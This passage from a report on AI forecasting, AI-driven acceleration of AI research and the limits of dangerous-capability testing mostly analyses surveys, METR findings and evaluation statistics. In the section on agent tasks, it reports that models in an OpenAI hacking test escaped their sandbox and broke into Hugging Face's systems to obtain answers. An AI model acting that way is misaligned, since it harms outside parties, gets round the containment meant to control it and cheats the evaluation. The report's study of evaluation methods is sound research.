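Some skills can improve abruptly even when the loss falls smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and models above a certain size did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

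Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. Many tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

The ten-step task from earlier shows how this can happen, provided that each step's chance of success does not depend on the others.

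| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of 10 | Whole 10-step task | Whole 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% | 61% |

A modest improvement from 8 to 9.5 correct steps on a ten-step task raises the rate of finished tasks more than fivefold. On the 50-step task, models rarely succeed until they get about 95% of steps right, and then their success rate climbs steeply.

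Risk often depends on whether a model can finish the whole task. A person who wants to break into a network gains little from a model that gets most of the steps right and then fails. The smooth measure may explain a jump after the fact without making it less important, but it can also give warning. If evaluators know that accuracy per step has risen from 80% to 90% and is still rising, they can estimate when whole-task success will become likely. This estimate assumes that steps are independent. Models that correct their own mistakes will do better than the table suggests, and a model that cannot do one of the required steps will always fail the task.

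Metrics do not explain every sudden jump. Bengio and colleagues cite the addition of large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step, so the jump came from a new way of using the models. They conclude that particular abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. They add that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are and do not yet know whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

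### Surveys and tournaments

People can consider evidence that trend lines leave out, such as a new training method or a chip shortage. Scoring their forecasts can show whether they do so accurately.

In the largest recent forecasting exercise, an online survey, 421 people predicted AI developments up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the outcomes.

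| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

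The benchmark forecasts were good, though OpenAI's o3 made two of them easier by scoring 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath soon after the survey opened. The largest error was in cybersecurity. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might bring scrutiny.

Forecasters did less well on dangerous abilities. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens. Here it is (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3, or 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. Three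 questions are too few for a firm judgement, but they are closer to the decisions governments face than a mathematics score is.

Other groups have usually expected too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 38 short-term predictions that 169 people made in 2022. Superforecasters, who have proven records on general questions, did about as well overall as subject experts. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that respondents underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all.

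The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of experts made a similar mistake in 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. The survey opened on 20 April, and on 8 May, while it was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

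The worst forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%, and thinks the mistake was to overestimate how much harder it is for AI to make new discoveries than to solve hard problems with known answers.

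Long-range surveys also depend heavily on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), discusses a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about two milestones. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second milestone also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but that hardly explains a 69-year gap. A year earlier, the medians had been 2060 and 2164. Answers that change so much in one year and differ so much between related questions can't support precise planning.

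AI systems may eventually make better forecasts than these panels. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems in a summer 2026 tournament, but the margin was far from statistically significant. Success on ordinary questions may not carry over to scientific advances, however. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific events in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. Its predicted dates were on average nine and a half months too late. Newer models and specialised forecasting systems may do better.

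### Modelling AI development

The most ambitious forecasts simulate how AI progress comes about. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, maintains one such model. A central milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first version of the model estimated the effective compute required to reach this milestone based on the time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

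*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much the forecast depends on two judgements. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three working years to one. A simplified version of the calculation starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 70-minute horizon in February 2026 and assumes a working year of 2,000 hours.

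| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three working years | 12.3 | October 2031 | March 2030 |
| One working year | 10.7 | January 2031 | September 2029 |

Together, the two changes bring the date forward by about two years, mostly because of the doubling time. Kokotajlo's own median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Those dates are earlier than the ones in the table partly because the doublings can speed up in the full model.

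By August the group had lost some confidence in this approach. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called its weaknesses "huge". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and experts disagree about how much the doublings will speed up. The group added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

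The *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the pace of AI progress, while most surveys underestimated it, often by more. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months in reality.

In November METR published evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that progress there was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI for which a company would give up all its human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027.

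Several simpler methods served as checks on this forecast, and most gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because several of them rely on the same METR estimate or on Anthropic's own reports. If that evidence overstates AI's contribution, the forecasts that rely on it will all be too early.

### Where forecasts stood in late November 2026

On 13 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer, announced a change of mind. On 25 November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a forecast for "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Two days later Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long argued for later dates, argued for a slower timeline in a debate that Patel published. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026),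 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz surveyed many of that month's forecasts and added another.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
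| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Legg's and Erdil's forecasts are compatible because Legg's milestone is much easier to reach. But Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree, since their milestones are similar and Erdil gives a lower probability even with an extra year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected even slower progress in spring 2026, before much of this evidence appeared. It used a demanding definition that required AI to outperform strong professionals in every non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median forecast is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20% chance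 by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

Bengio and colleagues present four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from a complete stall to AI that matches human remote workers, and treat all four as plausible. In the stall scenario, AI in 2030 can do a range of tasks that take people hours. Models have already passed that point in software but are less advanced in other work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on the institute's own tasks. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

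### Making a forecast usable

A usable forecast includes a probability distribution, a rule for deciding whether the forecast came true, and the action that depends on it. "AGI by 2030" includes none of these, so it gives a government very little information.

The distribution matters because planning often depends on the early end of the range. Genewein and colleagues note that when growth is exponential or faster, uncertainty widens so quickly that the median may be of little use for making decisions. A developer whose median date is 2030 still has to prepare for 2027 if it gives that year a 15% chance.

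The resolution rule should specify the measure, its version, the deadline, and what happens if the measure is discontinued. One question in the 2025 survey was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category, so nobody could score the answers. METR has changed its task set twice in 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

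Forecasts also influence decisions more when they are conditional. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a policy would change it. They recommend asking how the forecast shifts under different policies, and agreeing in advance on observations that would force a rethink. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study that did something similar, in which superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Their estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. An official who learns that AI has done so then knows roughly how much more seriously to take the possibility of such rapid progress.

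One trigger Sarma and colleagues suggest is AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself. A developer could define this as a 50% time horizon of 80 hours on METR's November task set, and decide that stronger safeguards must be ready when AI reaches it. If the horizon was 40 hours on 20 November and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 80 hours in early March 2027, or in late May if doubling takes six months. If the safeguards take four months to build, work can start in late January on the slower path, but on the faster one it should have started in early November, before METR had published the result.

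## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

When capability starts to rise faster, what is likely to happen next depends on the cause. A one-time increase in computing power gives a single jump, while a lasting improvement in how a company does research gives a steeper trend. If AI does part of the research, each better model may also speed up work on the next one, and progress would keep accelerating. The table compares the three cases for a company whose models used to gain 10 points a year on an index and then gained 20 in one year.

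| Cause of the gain | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time increase in computing power | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Research that stays twice as fast | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Research that speeds up by half again each year | 20 | 30 | 45 | 95 |

In these invented figures the first year is the same in all three cases, but the gain after three years ranges from 40 to 95 points.

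In the compounding case, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. This is a simple form of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term more strictly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and might never reach it. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) cites economic models in which automated research produces many years of progress in months, though experts disagree about how likely that is.

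### The research loop and its brakes

Researchers think of a change to a model's design or training, write code to test it and run experiments. Anthropic has called a change that works a "compute multiplier", according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Such a change might give the same result with half the computing power. A model's effective compute combines these multipliers with the computing power used to train it. The improved model then helps researchers find the next multiplier.

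AI has taken over some of these steps much faster than others. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Claude also does well at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program run four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

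Choosing what to work on is harder to automate and to test. In one project, Anthropic had AI agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

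Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what to do next. An AI judge that knew how each session had ended preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, these percentages don't show that the models have better judgement than researchers. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models were compared with the same human choices.

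Two constraints slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Experiments need chips, which stay scarce however quickly AI writes the code. Ideas also get harder to find because researchers tend to use up the easy improvements first, and if AI doubled the pace of discovery, those would run out twice as fast.

Because of the second brake, a constant speed-up from AI is not enough to keep progress at a new, faster rate. Suppose total research labour has to double every year to keep progress steady, and hiring provides this. If progress now runs twice as fast, labour has to double every six months. Hiring still provides only one doubling a year, so AI has to provide the other. If AI made research 5 times faster at the start, it would have to make it 10 times faster a year later to maintain the doubled rate. Progress compounds only if better models raise research speed by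 more than this yearly doubling.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which includes measures of pre-training and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

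METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

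The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison understates a real gain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes recent differences harder to measure.

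METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025. The progress multiplier is how many times faster overall capability advances because AI helps with the research. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, the multiplier is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Using the all-developer figure of 1.4 instead of 1.9 gives a multiplier of about 1.3. People still do essential work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

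Readers can examine the trend in the index, but nobody outside can check the most important step in this argument, METR's reasoning for giving AI most of the credit. METR disclosed that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR itself said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

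Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR's independence is still quite valuable, because it published its criticism of the redactions even though it could lose access later as a result.

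In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version included a central estimate just below two, which the public version left out. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 means little scientifically, but a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy applies at a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low.

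### From faster researchers to faster progress

AI can make researchers several times faster without making overall progress several times faster, because experiments and training runs still take computing power. A simple formula describes the relationship:

progress multiplier = (labour speed-up)^α

The exponent α (alpha) determines how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster. If α is 1, researchers who work four times as fast make progress four times as fast. If α is 0.5, they make progress only twice as fast. To double the rate of progress, researchers have to work 2^(1/α) times as fast.

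Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reaches an α of about 0.4 in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt starts with the speed of algorithmic progress:

algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labour becomes four times as fast and computing power stays the same, algorithms improve 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. By the same method, doubling the overall rate of progress would require labour to become about 5.3 times as fast.

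Cotra calculates how much labour would have to speed up to double the pace of AI progress. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so the labour speed-up has to be the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the spring, it gave a far higher estimate of the productivity uplift needed to double the pace of progress. It put its staff's uplift at about 4 times and said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times as much, which implies an uplift of about 40 times.

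| Estimate | Labour speed-up that doubles progress | Implied α | Multiplier if labour is 4 times as fast | Multiplier if labour is 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, low end | 4 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Greenblatt | 5.3 | 0.42 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt reads its model | 8 | 0.33 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Cotra, high end | 9 | 0.32 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | 40 | 0.19 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

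Much of the dispute is over the value of α. People who agree that researchers are four times as fast can still disagree about whether progress has doubled or sped up by less than a third. A company that assumes the lowest value will think it has plenty of time before its own models double the pace of progress.

Nobody has measured the labour exponent, α, well. Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those values the same calculation gives a required speed-up of between 3.7 and 21. Anthropic's figure of 40 is above that range. Under Greenblatt's central assumptions, a true 40-fold speed-up would make progress more than five times as fast.

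Part of the disagreement may be about what "4 times" means. Greenblatt uses the term "serial labour acceleration" for the case where every employee does everything faster, including thinking, reading and meetings. A fourfold increase in staff is worth much less, because people have to coordinate and some steps can't start until others finish. Asking how long last week's work would have taken without AI gives a different number, since people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on them, so the time saved is a poor measure of what they were worth. If Anthropic's 4 was only a loose impression of productivity, its 40 can't be used to calculate α.

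### Self-reports and trials

Anthropic's staff have reported growing productivity gains from AI. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who reported a 50% productivity boost, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. By the autumn staff were informally reporting about 12 times as much, according to Cotra.

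Anthropic thought the true figure in March was somewhat below 4. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for serial labour acceleration with Mythos Preview was 1.55. Anthropic's engineers were also adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

The best reason to doubt self-reports is a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed it was making them faster. In its follow-up, METR (2026) describes such self-estimates as potentially "quite unreliable".

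The follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, while the 47 new recruits were 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks these numbers are probably a lower bound on the speedup, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI had started to drop out. Some developers refused to work without AI even for pay, which METR had cut from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

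The slowdown measured in early 2025 is no longer a good estimate of AI's effect, but the trial's lesson about self-reports still holds. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they predicted a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had the earlier trial in mind.

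METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot that avoids the dropout problem because nobody has to work without AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up, which is large for models released only about four months apart. But a computer can score this task automatically, and models improve fastest at that kind of work. The gain is also relative to Opus 4.6, so it can't be compared directly with the staff's estimates, which are relative to having no AI.

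METR's assessment of Anthropic provides another check on the self-reports. Under Greenblatt's formula, a progress multiplier of 1.7 requires a labour speed-up of about 3.7, which is well above Greenblatt's guess for the spring but well below the 12 that staff reported in the autumn. If staff are 12 times as fast, the multiplier of 1.7 implies an α of only about 0.2, close to the low figure that Greenblatt found hard to believe. Staff may instead be overestimating their speed, or much of their extra effort may already be going into harder ideas. Cotra prefers the last explanation, and thinks the speed-up needed for the same multiplier today may be about 10 because several months of fast progress have used up easy improvements. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

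Simple arithmetic gives some reason to doubt the 12. Suppose AI makes 80% of a researcher's work ten times as fast and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A ten-hour job then takes 2.8 hours, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-up could not exceed 5. A researcher can become 12 times as fast only if the work that AI doesn't speed up took no more than about 8% of the original time. Anthropic puts the share of work spent setting direction in single digits, so 12 is possible, but only if AI greatly speeds up nearly everything else.

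### The case that progress will slow

O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster coding mostly shifts the delay to later steps. A team can prepare an experiment in hours instead of days, but it still has to wait for chips, electricity, clean data and someone to verify the result. The formula partly supports this argument. If experiment compute stays fixed, Greenblatt's central estimate implies that even a 12-fold labour speed-up makes algorithms improve only about four times as fast.

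However, computing power doesn't have to stay fixed. If AI makes ideas easier to generate, a company has good reason to spend more on testing them. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this probably happened. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, which is separate from that used for research experiments. If a company increases labour and experiment compute by the same factor, then under Greenblatt's exponents 55% of the extra algorithmic progress comes from labour and 45% from compute. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% puts AI's share of the acceleration at 44%.

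Tadepalli's estimate assumes that extra computing power costs no more per unit than before, though a company may have to outbid rivals for chips or take them from paying customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost per unit rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute. The summary also quotes an Anthropic researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

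Tadepalli's argument matters more for what governments can do about the gain than for whether AI caused it. If Anthropic bought more experiment compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI is still an indirect cause of the whole gain. But part of that gain then depends on compute, which a government can count and limit. By Greenblatt's numbers, researchers who are four times as fast make progress 1.75 times as fast with fixed experiment compute, and 3 times as fast if experiment compute also quadruples. METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of bottlenecks is redacted. Tadepalli's reading is that compute will not hold Anthropic back as long as the company can keep adding more.

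A more basic objection is that AI may not have caused the acceleration. The writer nostalgebraist makes this case in a recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents because they were still too weak. Anthropic's rate did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have received the same one-time benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. This explanation fits the public record well, since the top score across all companies shows only one break in its trend. It is also partly compatible with METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025, but METR thinks AI is the main reason progress is still fast now.

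Some sceptics expect progress to be limited by tasks that a computer can't score, such as deciding which research question matters or when to abandon a line of work. If AI can't learn these skills, human judgement will limit the pace of development, however fast everything else becomes.

Anthropic replies that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the work Claude does best. It also expects research judgement to improve with further training, as other qualitative skills have. Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall, but accepts that this could happen if judgement doesn't improve with scale, or if chip factories and power grids can't keep up.

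These explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If Anthropic has had a delayed, one-time benefit from reasoning training, its index should keep rising at about the present rate or slow down. If AI is driving the gains and they compound, the index should rise even faster, as long as the benchmarks in it are hard enough to show the change. If computing power for experiments is the main limit, the companies that add the most should pull ahead of those with equally good models but fewer chips. Outsiders could test that last prediction only if developers disclosed how much computing power they use for research.

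## What tests for dangerous abilities can show

Before releasing a much better model, a developer needs to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or automate AI research. Developers and some governments test for these abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of government testing. A model that passes a test can do what the test requires, but a failure shows only that the testers did not find the ability with the effort they made.

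*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind many safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. One is that a model probably can't cause harm with an ability it doesn't show in tests. The other is that evaluators will see early forms of a dangerous ability before the full one appears. A jump in capability weakens both premises, because testers have little experience with the new model and the ability may have skipped its early forms.

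### Four kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). The result shows that the model had the knowledge, but not that a beginner could apply that knowledge in a laboratory.

In an agent task, the model gets tools and has to do a whole job, such as breaking into a practice network. Success on these tasks is stronger evidence, especially in cybersecurity, where a practice network can closely resemble a real one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an extreme case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models taking an internal hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the answers. The break-in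 proved that they could attack a real company, even though their test score was worthless.

In expert red-teaming, specialists search for harmful uses of a model and for ways around its safeguards. They can change their approach as they learn about the model, so they may find problems that no fixed test covers. But Bengio and colleagues report that the results depend heavily on the team's members, instructions and number of attempts. They warn that a team's failure to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low.

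Trials with human participants measure uplift directly by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. They are slow and expensive, and a small trial can miss a real effect.

| Kind of test | What a success shows | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model has the knowledge | Other prompts might bring the knowledge out |
| Agent task | The model can do this job alone with these tools | Better tools or more attempts might work |
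| Expert red-teaming | At least one route to harm exists | There may be routes this team did not think of |
| Human trial | People like the participants do better with AI | The effect may be too small to detect, or larger for skilled users |

The largest public laboratory trial shows how hard a failure can be to interpret. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

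The AI group's completion rate for the core tasks was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tripling of the completion rate, but not against a doubling. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting a true doubling. Some results suggested a smaller benefit. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and an analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

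Computer-based trials have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. CSIS cites another study in which AI gave non-experts 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have.

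Text can't teach people to work with their hands, but this explains only part of the laboratory result, according to Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so the laboratory result is weak evidence about current models.

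### What a negative result is worth

Suppose testers run a task *n* times and the model fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate, about 3/*n*.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the approximation gives 30%) |
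| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A model that fails all 300 attempts in a test could still have a success rate of about 1%, the 95% upper confidence bound. At the upper bound for any such test, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most in hacking, where attempts take little time or money and the attacker can quickly see whether one has worked. In biology, a single attempt can take weeks.

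The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which can be far from true. Nguyen and Fithian found that models usually succeed on every attempt at a task or fail on every attempt. If testers run 20 tasks ten times each without a success, treating the 200 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 1.5%, but the bound is about 15% if the repeats add no information.

To decide on a release, a developer also needs to know how likely the model is to have the dangerous ability. This depends on how likely that was before the test (the prior), how often the test detects the ability when it is present (the sensitivity), and how often it gives a false alarm. A success proves that the model did the task, but it can still be a false alarm because the task usually stands for a broader ability. For example, a model might answer virology questions better than experts and still be little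 help to a novice in a laboratory.

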